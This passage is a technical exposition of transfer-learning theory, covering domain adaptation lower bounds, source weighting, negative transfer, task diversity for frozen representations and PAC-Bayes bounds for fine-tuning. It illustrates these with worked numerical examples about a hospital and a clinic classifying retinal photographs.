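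How many unlabelled examples this takes is another matter. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, studied a class with only two classifiers, one that flags everybody and one that flags nobody. The learner knows that one of the two is perfect on the target, that covariate shift holds, and that every input is at least half as likely in the source as in the target. The divergence is zero. Even so, no learner can get its target risk below ε with probability 1 − δ unless the two samples together contain at least

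√((1 − 2(ε + δ))·N)

examples, where N is the number of possible inputs and ε + δ is below one half. With N = 10¹² and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 775,000. A single labelled example from the target would be enough.

The square root comes from the birthday paradox. Suppose the hospital's patients are spread evenly over all N inputs, half of them diseased, and the clinic sees either only the diseased half or only the healthy half. Unlabelled clinic photographs give no information about the labels until the same input appears in both samples, which takes on the order of √N draws. Assuming that similar inputs have similar labels still leaves a large lower bound. If the labelling rule has Lipschitz constant L and there are d features, the bound is the same expression with (L + 1)^d in place of N. For L = 3 and 20 features it is about 810,000, and each further feature doubles it.

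Ben-David and Urner also proved a more encouraging result for the case where a margin separates the two classes on the target. The learner can divide the input space into small boxes, discard the hospital photographs in any box that contains no clinic photograph, and fit a classifier to the rest. The number of labelled source examples needed then depends on the VC dimension in the usual way, and most of the data are unlabelled target examples. In principle, even source labels alone can be enough. Under covariate shift, if the labelling rule is smooth and the source covers every region that the target does, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest hospital photograph does well at the clinic given enough hospital photographs. But for ten features, L = 1 and the same ε and δ, the sample size that guarantees this is around 10³⁷.

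Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, drop the divergence and ask which kind of data a problem requires. Their learner chooses one of a set of candidate feature maps and labels each target input by its nearest source neighbours in the resulting features. They assume that at least one candidate keeps all the information needed to classify the source, places every target input close to some source input, and puts inputs close together only if they have the same best label in both domains. They call this the Statistical IRM Assumption, after invariant risk minimisation, an earlier method that looks for features on which one classifier is best in every domain.

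The difficulty is identifying the good candidate. Suppose the learner must choose between two features, the number of lesions and the colour tint of the photograph, and only the number of lesions works at the clinic.

- If tint does not predict disease at the hospital, the labelled source data already rules it out. Source data is enough.
- If the hospital happened to photograph its sicker patients with a warmer lamp, both features work there. But if the clinic's tints lie far outside the hospital's range, unlabelled clinic photographs rule out tint, because it fails to bring the two sites together.
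- If the clinic's tints do fall within the hospital's range, but suggest different diagnoses from the lesions, both features look equally good. The learner needs labels from the clinic, though only enough to see which feature makes fewer mistakes.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that source data is enough if and only if every candidate that classifies the source perfectly also matches the labels of the two domains correctly. With unlabelled target data, this only has to hold for the candidates that also place target inputs close to source inputs. When target labels are needed, the paper bounds the number required by a measure of the richness of the candidate set. These results apply even when the source and target inputs don't overlap, where a divergence bound would be useless. However, the guarantees require large samples, clear margins between the classes, and a set of candidates that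 contains a good one.

### How much weight to give the source

Once the clinic has labelled some photographs, it can train on both samples by minimising

α·R̂_T(h) + (1 − α)·R̂_S(h)

where R̂_T(h) and R̂_S(h) are the empirical risks of h on m target and n source examples, and α is the weight given to the target. Ben-David and colleagues bounded the result in the same 2010 paper as their divergence bound. Up to logarithmic factors, the excess risk of the trained classifier within its class is, with high probability, at most

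2·√( V·(α²/m + (1 − α)²/n) ) + 2·(1 − α)·A

V is the VC dimension, and A is the total mismatch between the tasks, the sum of half the estimated divergence, its sampling term, and λ. The square root measures the noise from having finite samples and is smallest when every example has equal weight. The last term accounts for the error from training on the wrong task, and it is zero at α = 1.

The best α balances the two. Once there are V/A² target labels, the best α is 1, and the bound is lowest if the clinic ignores the source completely, however large the source is. With V = 1,000 and A = 0.5, this takes 4,000 labels. With fewer labels, the source still gets some weight. For 100,000 source examples, the best α is 0.012 with 200 target labels, 0.16 with 2,000 and 0.78 with 3,900. At 200 labels, each clinic photograph counts about six times as much as a hospital one.

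The threshold compares two upper bounds, so it marks where source data stops improving the guarantee. Source data may still be useful beyond that point. At the threshold, the guarantee on the excess risk equals 2A, which is 1 in this example and therefore vacuous. Reducing it to 0.1 with target labels alone would take 400,000 of them. Restoring the logarithmic factors, with 100,000 source examples and δ = 0.05, raises the threshold from 4,000 to roughly 100,000 labels. A also includes a term for the error in estimating the divergence, which was about 1.98 for the same V in the previous section's example. That term alone would reduce the simplified threshold to about 255 labels. The clinic would then be discarding the hospital's data because it couldn't measure how similar the two sites are, rather than because they differ.

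### Least squares, worked exactly

Linear regression allows the same comparison without loose constants. Suppose the output is y = x·θ + noise, where x has d independent standard normal features and the noise has variance σ². If the learner fits θ by least squares on m target examples, its average excess risk under the squared loss is exactly

σ²·d/(m − d − 1)

for m above d + 1. The excess risk is the squared distance between the fitted coefficients and the true ones. Given the inputs, its average is σ² times the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the matrix of inputs, and for normal inputs this trace averages d/(m − d − 1). With σ² = 1 and d = 100, the excess risk is 2.04 at m = 150 and 0.11 at m = 1,000. Since the noise alone contributes a risk of 1, a model trained on 150 examples has about three times the lowest possible risk.

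Lad and Hao (2026), in *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, use this formula as a baseline and work out what happens if the learner adds n examples from a different task. Let Δ be the distance between the coefficients of the two tasks. Pooling the samples and fitting one model gives an average excess risk of at least

σ²·d/(m + n − d − 1) + (n/(m + n))²·Δ²

The first term is smaller than before because there are more examples. The second is a bias, since the fitted model settles between the two tasks. The formula leaves out only a non-negative term that Lad and Hao argue is small. With 1,000 source examples, d = 100 and σ² = 1, it gives these values:

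| Target examples | Target only | Pooled, Δ = 0 | Pooled, Δ = 0.5 | Pooled, Δ = 1 | Pooled, Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.04 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 3.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 1.05 |

At Δ = 1, pooling cuts the excess risk by more than half with 150 target examples but nearly triples it with 1,000. The increase is negative transfer, where the learner would have done better without the source. So whether a source is harmful depends on the number of target labels as well as on the source. With an unlimited source, the pooled excess risk tends to Δ², and training on the target alone is better once m exceeds d + 1 + σ²d/Δ². This threshold is 201 examples for Δ = 1 and 501 for Δ = 0.5. Apart from the d + 1, it has the same form as V/A², a measure of capacity divided by the squared mismatch.

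Lad and Hao study retrieval-guided fine-tuning, which searches a collection of datasets for the one that best fits the new task and trains on it together with the target data. Their retriever fits a model to each candidate dataset and picks the one whose coefficients are closest to those fitted on the target. A correct choice gives the learner more data from the right task, but a wrong one introduces bias, so the probability of failure multiplies the bias term.

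Suppose there are 150 target examples and ten datasets of 1,000 examples each. One dataset comes from the target's own task, and the other nine come from tasks that differ from it by Δ = 2 in unrelated directions. If retrieval fails 5% of the time, the formula gives an excess risk of 0.25, compared with 0.36 for pooling all ten datasets and 2.04 for training on the target examples alone. Pooling is better than retrieval once the failure rate exceeds about 9%. Lad and Hao prove that the failure rate falls exponentially once the tasks are far enough apart relative to the estimation noise, though it rises with the number of candidates. They assume, without deriving it, that the fine-tuned model is the least-squares solution. They also leave the constants in their conditions unspecified and did not test the theory on real collections or trained nonlinear models. I think the exact formulas are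 a reliable guide to the trade-off, but the analysis is weak evidence about fine-tuning an actual language model.

### Limits that hold for every algorithm

The figures so far are for particular methods, but a minimax lower bound applies to any method. For a given class of source–target pairs, it gives a risk that even the best algorithm cannot beat on its worst pair in the class.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2019) proved the first such rates that depend on both sample sizes. They assume that source and target share a best classifier, a relaxed form of covariate shift, and that classifiers with nearly the lowest risk disagree with the best one on few inputs (a Bernstein class condition). They relate the tasks by a transfer exponent ρ, such that a classifier with a source excess risk of ε has a target excess risk of at most the order of ε^(1/ρ). A source excess risk of 0.01 therefore keeps the target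 excess risk around 0.01 if ρ = 1, but the target excess risk may be around 0.1 if ρ = 2. For a fixed class, n source labels are then worth on the order of n^(1/ρ) target labels, so at ρ = 2 the hospital's 10,000 labels would be worth about 100 from the clinic. In 2024 they replaced the exponent with a curve that gives the largest target excess risk possible for each source excess risk. Hanneke and colleagues (2023) found that a learner that has to estimate the relation from data can do worse than one that is given it in advance.

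*Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning* (Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues, 2020) allows the two tasks to have different best predictors. It covers linear regression and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, where the learner knows one of the two layers and learns the other. The inputs and label noise are assumed to be normally distributed, and the labels to come from a model of the same form as the learner's. The transfer distance Δ is the root-mean-square difference between the true source and target predictions on target inputs. For linear regression with one output, it equals the Δ of the least-squares example.

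With d = 100, σ² = 1 and 150 target examples, their theorem gives three ranges:

- For Δ above 0.68, the excess risk in the worst case is at least 0.0026, and no amount of source data lowers this floor. It falls only in proportion to 1/m.
- For smaller Δ the floor shrinks, but it still does not depend on the number of source examples. At Δ = 0.5 it is 0.0017.
- For Δ close to zero, below 0.0065 if there are 1,000 source examples, source and target examples both reduce the floor. If the inputs have the same distribution in both tasks, one source example is worth one target example.

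Least squares on the target data alone has an excess risk of 2.04 here, about 800 times the lower bound in the first range. The theorem therefore shows how the error scales with m and that source data cannot replace target labels when the tasks differ, but it does not help anyone decide how many labels to collect.

### What a source is worth if its labels point slightly the wrong way

Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, give a more concrete exchange rate for classification. In their model, the source's decision boundary may be tilted relative to the target's by up to τ, and s measures how strongly the source labels point in the target's direction. Up to constant factors, the best possible excess risk in the worst case is

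1 / ( m + s²/(1/n + τ²) )

The second term in the denominator is the number of target labels that the source data is equivalent to. More source data reduces 1/n but does not change τ², so this number can never exceed s²/τ². With s = 1 and τ = 0.1, 1,000 source examples are equivalent to 91 target labels, 10,000 to 99, and an infinite number to 100. Even with perfect knowledge of the source, several target boundaries remain possible, and only target labels can distinguish them.

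They also studied a weighted mix of the two samples. At each input, each domain has a score, which is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", multiplied by how common the input is. The more likely label in the mix is "yes" if the weighted sum of the two scores is positive and "no" if it is negative. If the target's score is 0.2 and the source's is −0.3, that label is wrong for the target once the source's weight exceeds 0.4. If the source's score has the opposite sign to the target's and half its size at every input, the label flips everywhere once the source has more than two thirds of the weight. When every example counts equally, a clinic with 200 labelled examples of its own passes that point if it adds more than 400 such source examples.

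A source can do harm even if mixing it with the target data leaves the best classifier unchanged. Chen and Feng compare two such sources, each given equal weight with the target. Labels in the first source lean the same way as in the target but three times as strongly, and labels in the second lean the opposite way half as strongly. Suppose training brings the excess risk on the mix down to 0.05, measured with the hinge loss, which also penalises correct answers that are not confident enough. The target excess risk is then at most 0.025 with the first source but may be as high as 0.20 with the second. Opposing labels partly cancel in the mix, so a mistake that adds little excess risk there can add much more on the target. Low error on the combined data is therefore poor evidence of low error at the clinic.

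Chen and Feng's procedure proposes a classifier that uses the source data, tests it on separate labelled target data, and trains on the target data alone if the classifier does badly. Within their model, the procedure comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate without being given s or τ. It also does no worse than the target-only rate, up to the same factor, whatever the source. Weighting can still fail if the source labels are systematically reversed. A learner that flips them gets an accurate classifier, but a support vector machine (a classifier fitted with the hinge loss) that keeps the original labels and can only choose non-negative weights has an exponentially larger worst-case excess risk, provided the target sample is at most half the size of the source sample. This holds even if the weights are chosen with the knowledge that the labels are reversed.

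## When does a frozen representation carry over to a new task?

The divergence bounds and weighted mixes discussed earlier require the source and target to share one set of labels. ImageNet and the clinic have no labels in common, so the engineer freezes the ImageNet representation and trains only a new head on the 200 photographs. McNamara and Balcan proved a bound on the target risk of this procedure, and *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness* (McNamara, 2019) gives the proof with worked parameters.

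### A function in place of the divergence

Write ĥ for the representation learned on the source task, f_S for the head trained along with it, and f_T for the head trained later on target labels. The theorem assumes that there is a non-decreasing function ω such that, for every head f,

min R_T(g∘ĥ) ≤ ω(R_S(f∘ĥ))

where the minimum runs over all heads g. The left side is the lowest target risk that any head can reach on the frozen features. If ω(0.05) = 0.08, a source network with a risk of 0.05 guarantees that some head on its features has a target risk of at most 0.08. Nobody has to know in advance which head that is, because the target labels are there to find it.

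The divergence bound concerned one predictor used on both source and target. Here the two tasks share a representation but have separate heads, and their labels can mean different things. Redko and colleagues therefore list no divergence for this bound in their overview of transfer bounds. Instead, ω includes the difference between the tasks, along with everything that the joint error λ covered.

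Let n and m be the numbers of source and target labels, V the VC dimension of the class of whole networks, and v that of the class of heads. Both tasks have yes/no labels. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T(f_T∘ĥ) ≤ ω( R̂_S(f_S∘ĥ) + 2·√((2V·ln(2en/V) + 2·ln(8/δ))/n) ) + 4·√((2v·ln(2em/v) + 2·ln(8/δ))/m)

The capacity of the whole network appears only in the source term, where labels are plentiful. The scarce target labels pay only for the head. The proof has four steps:

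1. By the VC theorem for heads, the target risk of f_T exceeds its empirical risk by at most half of the last term.
2. Training chose f_T because it has the lowest empirical risk, so the best head g has an empirical risk at least as high.
3. By the VC theorem again, the empirical risk of g exceeds its true risk by at most the other half.
4. The true risk of g is at most ω of the source risk, and the VC theorem for whole networks bounds the source risk by the empirical source risk plus the square root inside ω.

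The assumption always holds if ω is a constant function equal to the lowest target risk that any head can reach on ĥ. The theorem is then true but useless, because that risk is what the clinic wants to know. It is informative only when someone can derive a small ω from facts about the two tasks.

### What the smaller target term saves

McNamara compares the bound with training from scratch for a small network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output. It has 55 weights. The VC dimension of such a network grows in proportion to 55·ln 55, and he sets the unknown constant to 1, which gives V ≈ 220. Each head weight is +1 or −1, so there are only 2⁵ = 32 heads and v is at most 5. With δ = 0.05, and in the favourable limit where ω contributes nothing, the terms to add are these:

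| Target labels | Whole network from scratch | Head on frozen features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.39 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

To bring the term down to 0.5, training from scratch needs about 50,000 labels and the frozen representation about 6,300. That is about an eighth as many, but a clinic with 200 labels has too few for either method.

Much of the remaining looseness comes from the VC argument. With only 32 heads, the engineer can use the formula for a finite number of candidates in step 1. In step 3, the best head g is fixed before anyone draws the target sample, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single predictor is enough. If each step is allowed a failure probability of 0.0125, the target term at 200 labels is 0.14 + 0.10 = 0.24, compared with 2.26 in the VC version. The finite-candidate formula does not apply to heads used in practice, because their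 weights are real-valued. A linear head on the 2,048 features of ResNet-50 has v = 2,049, and it takes about 2.3 million labels to bring the VC target term down to 0.5.

A smaller bound does not imply a smaller risk. Training from scratch could find any network that combines the frozen layers with a new head, so the best network from scratch is at least as good. McNamara argues that with few target labels, a learner who found that best network could not verify that they had found it.

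### A network for which ω can be written down

McNamara and Balcan derive ω for a network with one hidden layer, under three assumptions. The first restricts the network: the activation function must be odd, meaning that a(−x) = −a(x), as for tanh but not for ReLU, and the head weights are ±1. The second requires a shared representation h on which one head has a source risk of at most ε and another a target risk of at most ε. The third concerns the inputs. In coordinates built from the shared and the learned weights, no point may be more than c times as likely in the target as any point equally far from the origin is in the source. If the coordinate axes are at right angles and both tasks have the same spherical normal distribution of inputs, then c = 1. Under these assumptions,

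ω(R) = c·R + ε·(1 + c)

Some pattern of sign flips turns the shared source head into the shared target head, and applying the same flips to the learned source head gives the new target head. The new network errs on a target input only if the shared target network errs there, which happens at most a fraction ε of the time, or if the two disagree. Because the activation is odd, flipping the sign of a feature has the same effect as moving to a mirrored input, and the third assumption makes such inputs common enough in the source. The disagreement rate on the target is therefore at most c times the rate at which the learned and shared networks disagree on the source. Those two networks can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on the source is at most R + ε. The new network's error on the target is therefore at most ε + c·(R + ε).

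This is the same triangle inequality as in the domain adaptation proof. With c = 1 the result is R + 2ε, which looks like the earlier bound with zero divergence and 2ε in place of λ.

Suppose the small network has a million source labels, an empirical source risk of 0.02, c = 1 and ε = 0.01. The source risk is then at most 0.154, ω is 0.174, and the bound with the 32 heads and 200 target labels is 0.42. At c = 3, ω alone is 0.50, the error rate of random guessing. For ImageNet and retinas, c would be extremely large, if it is finite at all, because the condition requires the two tasks to cover the same inputs and ImageNet's everyday photographs include almost no retinas.

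The third assumption also excludes a failure unrelated to input frequencies, which McNamara illustrates with an example. Each input has four measurements, x₁ to x₄. The source label is the sign of x₁ and the target label is the sign of x₂. A representation with the two features x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ works perfectly for both tasks, since the sum of the features is 2x₁ and their difference is 2x₂. But a learner that sees only the source task may equally well choose x₁ + x₃ and x₁ − x₃, whose sum is also 2x₁. These features don't contain x₂, so if the measurements are independent, any head trained on them has an error rate of one half on the target. More source data would not help the learner choose between the two representations, because both have zero source risk. A second source task that depends on x₂ would distinguish them.

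### Many source tasks

Tripuraneni and colleagues study task diversity in a setting with t source tasks, each with n labels, and a new task with m labels. All tasks share one representation h, and their inputs have the same distribution. The learner first fits one representation and a head for each source task, using all the source data together. It then freezes the representation and fits a new head to the m target labels.

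For any candidate representation h′, they define two quantities. The first is its average excess risk on the source tasks, with the best possible head for each. The second is its excess risk on the least favourable new task, again with the best head. The source tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every h′ in the class,

worst new-task excess risk ≤ (average source excess risk)/ν + ε

So diversity is itself an ω, the linear function R/ν + ε, applied to excess risks and derived from a collection of tasks instead of one. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess risk on the new task is then at most

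(1/ν)·√( (C(H) + t·C(F)) / (nt) ) + √( C(F)/m ) + ε

where C(H) and C(F) measure the capacity of the representations and of the heads. All nt source labels share the cost of the representation. Each source task must also learn its own head from its own n labels, which leaves a term C(F)/n under the root that more tasks don't reduce. The target labels pay only for one head. Training from scratch would put C(H) + C(F) over m.

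Earlier bounds did not make full use of the source labels. Maurer and colleagues (2016) assumed only that tasks are drawn at random from a task environment, and their bound falls as 1/√t + 1/√m, however many labels each source task has. They also gave an example in which this rate cannot be improved. With t = 40 source conditions, 1/√t is 0.16 whether the clinic has a hundred photographs of each or a million. The diversity condition replaces the assumption that tasks are drawn at random with an assumption about what the source tasks cover.

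Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, obtained a faster rate for the squared loss. In their basic model a linear map reduces d inputs to k features, and each label is a linear function of the features plus normal noise of variance σ². Up to constants and a logarithm, the average excess risk on the new task is

σ²·( k·d/(c·n·t) + k/m )

against σ²·d/m from scratch. Here c measures how well the source inputs cover the target inputs: in every direction, the source inputs must vary at least c times as much as the target inputs do (in variance). With σ² = 1, c = 1, d = 1,000 inputs, k = 10 features, forty source tasks of 10,000 labels and 200 target labels, the two terms are 0.025 and 0.05. From scratch the rate gives 5, which simply means that 200 labels can't determine 1,000 coefficients. The omitted logarithm is about 9 here and would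 raise the first term to 0.23, so the source data is less generous than it looks.

That figure is also an average over target tasks whose heads favour no direction. For one particular target, such as the disease the clinic cares about, Du and colleagues prove a weaker bound, with k²·d/(c·n·t) + k²/(c·n) + k/m in the brackets. The same numbers then give 0.31 instead of 0.075.

Both papers go beyond linear features. Du and colleagues allow any class of representations that reduces the input to k features, replacing k·d with a measure of how well the class can fit noise, provided that all tasks have the same input distribution. For example, each task could be to decide whether an ImageNet image belongs to one particular category. A single source task with many categories can also serve as many tasks, if the categories are diverse in the same sense. For two-layer ReLU networks, they limit the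 size of the weights instead of the number of features. The target term is then smaller than when training from scratch by a factor of √(total variance of the features / variance in their largest direction), which is ten if the largest direction carries 1% of the variance. Tripuraneni and colleagues treat deep tanh networks with linear heads, where the target term depends only on the norm of the last layers, and the complexity of all the layers below affects only the source term.

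### A feature that no source task uses

Suppose retinal diseases depend on two features, a lesion score and vessel width, which are independent and have variance 1. Each source task predicts a quantity that depends on one of them with weight 1, and the loss is squared error. For linear heads, ν is the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA/t, where the rows of A are the weights of the source heads. If five of ten source tasks use the lesion score and five use vessel width, ν = 0.5. If nine use the lesion score and one uses vessel width, ν = 0.1. If all ten use the lesion score, ν = 0 and the bound is infinite.

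The middle case shows where the factor 1/ν comes from. Suppose training learns the lesion feature perfectly, but its vessel feature captures only 96% of the variance of the true one. The one source task that relies on vessels has an excess risk of 0.04 and the other nine have none, so the average is 0.004. A new task that relies on vessels alone has an excess risk of 0.04, ten times the source average. The source term in the general rate shrinks with the square root of the amount of source data, so offsetting ν = 0.1 takes a hundred times as much data. With r features and head weights of length at most 1, ν can't exceed 1/r, so the factor 1/ν is at least r even when the source tasks are spread evenly over the features.

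When all ten tasks use lesions, training can replace the vessel feature with anything without raising any source risk. If that happens, a new task that depends on vessels fails completely, and adding photographs per source task or target labels for the head won't help. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) finds the same limit for models that predict whole distributions of outputs, where each head is a matrix. It extends diversity to these models and bounds the new task's squared error by a constant times the source average. The constant grows without bound if the source tasks leave a shared direction unused, and the features are also unconstrained wherever there are no training inputs.

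### Knowing ω, and checking diversity

Where theorists have derived ω, it depends on things a practitioner doesn't know. McNamara's formula uses ε, the quality of the best shared representation, and c, which refers to that representation's weights. *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions* (2021) gives a cleaner case with one source task, where the excess source risk equals the mean squared distance between the learned features and the true ones. The target head magnifies squared differences in the features at most L times, so the lowest excess target risk on the frozen features is at most L times the excess source risk. If L = 4 and the excess source risk is 0.01, that lowest excess target risk is at most 0.04. But such a source task reveals the entire representation, which a yes/no label does not. One could estimate ω by trying the transfer, but that takes target labels,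 and with those it is simpler to test the finished network.

The engineer can partly check diversity. If forty source heads fitted on ten features barely use one direction, the smallest eigenvalue of the fitted heads will be close to zero, and the corresponding feature can't be trusted. Well-spread heads are weaker evidence of diversity, because the true representation may have an eleventh feature that none of the forty tasks uses, and the source data would not reveal it. Diversity is defined relative to a set of new tasks, so it is always partly an assumption about the target.

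*When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) proves a limit on how well an algorithm can work out from the data which sources are worth using. It studies many tasks with different transfer exponents, which measure how well a low source risk carries over (see the previous section). An algorithm that doesn't know the exponents cannot, in general, match one that does, even if all tasks have the same best classifier. That assumption is stronger than a shared representation, which makes the impossibility result stronger too. The theorem concerns the worst case, and a particular collection of medical tasks may be much easier.

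### The error that more target labels cannot remove

A head trained on a frozen representation ĥ can never do better than the best head on ĥ, however many target labels are available. In the vessel example, this keeps the excess risk at 0.04 or above. Training from scratch has no such limit. If the input consists of 1,000 independent standard normal variables and the noise has variance 1, the exact least-squares formula from the previous section gives an excess risk of 0.04 at about 26,000 labels. With more labels than that, the clinic would do better to train from scratch.

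In this example, more source data would lower the floor, because an exactly shared representation exists and the learner just hasn't found it precisely. If no such representation exists, part of the floor remains even with unlimited source and target data, since McNamara's ω keeps the term ε·(1 + c). With ε = 0.02 and c = 3, the bound cannot fall below 0.08, although the best shared network errs on only 2% of target inputs.

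The rates of Tripuraneni and colleagues and of Du and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the true representation fits every task exactly and belongs to the class that the learner searches. The ε in the diversity condition is more limited than McNamara's. In one example, Tripuraneni and colleagues use it for new tasks whose heads lie slightly outside the mixtures of source heads, and it then appears in full in the final bound. They list relaxing the assumptions of exact sharing and a common input distribution as open problems. *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning* (2021) cites this accumulated representation error as the reason to adapt the whole network.

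### Weaker conditions since 2025

Much recent work applies the diversity condition to new kinds of models. *Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning* (2025), for example, uses it to link source and target error for diffusion models, which generate data such as images by removing noise step by step.

A milder requirement is that the source tasks cover just what the target task needs. *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (2025), which studies learning to act by trial and error, assumes that the weights of the new task's head are a linear combination of the source heads' weights. Under that assumption, ten lesion tasks are enough for an eleventh, provided the new inputs are sufficiently related to the training data. The guarantee does not cover a task with functions that training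 never explored.

*Beyond Task Diversity* (2025) drops the condition for linear bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions whose average reward is a linear function of their features. The tasks arrive one after another, and earlier analyses had assumed that any large enough group of them spans all the shared directions. The paper bounds the total reward lost over the whole sequence, which is a different goal from ours. Not knowing a direction loses no reward until a task needs it, and the learner can then use that task's trials to learn it. The clinic has only one new disease and 200 labels, so it can't average the loss from learning a missing direction over many tasks.

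Two other papers let the target data correct the representation. *Transfer Learning through Enhanced Sufficient Representation* (2025) adds features learned on the target to those from the source, instead of assuming that the source has supplied everything. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2025) works with the weights of the network directly. Training on the source tasks yields a matrix Q whose k columns are useful directions in which to move the weights away from a fixed starting point θ₀. For a new task, the learner sets

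θ = θ₀ + Q·α + P·w

where P holds k′ random directions, and only the k + k′ numbers in α and w are trainable. Since Q does not depend on the target labels, it adds no capacity term to the bound, so the new task pays for k + k′ numbers instead of millions. If the source tasks missed a direction that the new one needs, the random directions give the learner some chance of approximating it. On every dataset that the paper compares, the resulting guarantee is stronger than for training on the new task from scratch. The representation here is no longer strictly frozen, since any weight can move, though only within a small subspace chosen before the target labels arrive.

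## What do the bounds say once the transferred network is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning removes the error floor of a frozen representation because every weight can now change, but the hypothesis class again includes every setting of the network's weights. Keeping the weights close to their source values does little to tighten a VC bound. McNamara points out that the networks near the source network may have the same VC dimension as the full class, since even a slight change in the weights can relabel points close to the decision boundary. PAC-Bayes bounds do get tighter when the weights stay close to the source, and much of the theory of fine-tuning builds on them.

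### The pre-trained weights as a prior

A PAC-Bayes bound adds a penalty to the empirical risk that grows with the KL divergence between a prior P and a posterior Q. For fine-tuning, P is centred on the pre-trained weights and Q on the fine-tuned ones, so the divergence measures how far fine-tuning has moved the network.

Suppose a large clinic has 10,000 labelled photographs and δ is 0.05. A KL divergence of 5,000 adds about 0.50 to the bound on the error rate, which makes the bound useless for a yes/no question. A divergence of 50 adds about 0.05. If P and Q both add normal noise with standard deviation σ to the weights, these divergences correspond to fine-tuning moving the weights a distance of 100σ and 10σ.

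The same formula shows how far fine-tuning can move the network for a given penalty. To keep the penalty at 0.1 or less, the divergence may be at most 192 with 10,000 labels and 13 with 1,000. With 200 labels, no divergence is small enough, because the penalty is 0.13 even for a network that has not moved. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) draws the same conclusion for models fine-tuned on the short history of a single asset, which can hardly move before the penalty becomes too large. Pre-training on financial data would help by placing the prior closer to where fine-tuning needs to go.

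Without a source network, the prior has to come from somewhere else. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (2023) notes that a deep network's weights end up far from any uninformed prior after only a few epochs of training, so it trains a prior on one part of the sample and evaluates the bound on the rest. This uses up labels, which taking the prior from a source network does not. A meta-learner can learn the prior from many tasks.

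The bound requires noise in Q because a continuous prior gives any single setting of the weights zero probability, which makes the divergence infinite for one fixed network. More noise lowers the divergence, but the network must still work when its weights are disturbed. *LENSLLM* (2025), on choosing which language model to fine-tune, uses this construction for transformers, with noise around the pre-trained weights as the prior and around the fine-tuned weights as the posterior. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) places the prior around a language model's weights before reinforcement learning. Because its training examples count unequally, it uses a PAC-Bayes inequality for weighted sums, and it shows that replacing the sample size with an "effective" one would not give a valid bound.

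### How far does fine-tuning need to move?

McNamara and Balcan relate the size of the move to the source risk. P is a noisy copy of the source network, and the learner considers only a restricted set of noisy networks Q near it. The set must satisfy KL(Q‖P) ≤ ω(R_S) for every Q in it, where R_S is the risk of the source network on its own task. For a frozen representation, ω gave the lowest target risk that a new head could reach. Here it gives a limit on the divergence. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q in the set then satisfies

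R_T(Q) ≤ R̂_T(Q) + √( (ω(r) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) )

where r = R̂_S + 2·√((2V·ln(2en/V) + 2·ln(8/δ))/n) is the VC theorem's upper limit on the source risk. As before, n and m are the numbers of source and target labels, and V is the VC dimension of the whole network. V appears only next to the plentiful source labels, while the target labels pay only for the move.

The set must also be large enough to contain a network that does well on the target, or the first term will be high. After fine-tuning, the engineer can compute the divergence directly from the two sets of weights, but ω explains why a good source network should need only a small change to its weights to do well on the target.

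McNamara and Balcan work this out for a network with one hidden layer of k units, where k is odd. Each unit outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs, and its weight vector has length 1. The head weights are ±1, so the network takes a majority vote. The noisy version adds normal noise of variance σ² to every hidden weight and flips each head weight with probability 1 − q. The result needs two conditions:

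- There is a shared set of hidden weights on which one head has a source risk of at most ε. With another head, the noisy network has a target risk of at most ε.
- In coordinates built from the shared and the learned weights, no source input is more than c times as likely as another at the same distance from the origin.

The second condition concerns only the source inputs, whereas the frozen example compared source and target inputs. The argument then has three steps:

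1. As in the frozen example, the learned source network and the shared one disagree on at most R_S + ε of the source inputs.
2. Suppose the learned and shared weight vectors of one hidden unit differ by an angle θ. If the inputs are perfectly symmetric, the unit's sign changes on a fraction θ/π of them. The change decides the vote whenever the other k − 1 units are tied, which happens with probability at least 1/√(2(k − 1)).
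3. A large angle would therefore cause more disagreement than step 1 allows. No angle can exceed θ_max = π·√(2(k − 1))·c·(R_S + ε), or π if that is smaller.

The learner needs to search only within θ_max of the source weights, and the divergence is at most

ω(R_S) = (k/σ²)·(1 − cos θ_max) + k·(2q − 1)·log₂(q/(1 − q))

The first term pays for moving the hidden weights and the second for a completely new head.

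The small network of the previous section has 10 inputs and 5 hidden units. With c = 1, σ = 0.1, q = 0.9 and R_S + ε = 0.02, θ_max is about 10 degrees and ω is about 21. With 200 target labels the penalty is 0.27. A prior centred on zero weights gives a divergence of 263 and a penalty of 0.83.

This advantage disappears quickly as the source risk rises. The bound improves on the zero-centred prior only while θ_max is below 60 degrees, which requires c·(R_S + ε) to be below 1/(3·√(2(k − 1))). This limit is 0.118 for 5 hidden units and 0.011 for 499. With the VC term inside r, such a low source risk would take very many source examples to certify. The engineer can avoid that term because the source network is finished before fine-tuning starts, so about 74,000 held-out source examples are enough to estimate its risk to within 0.005.

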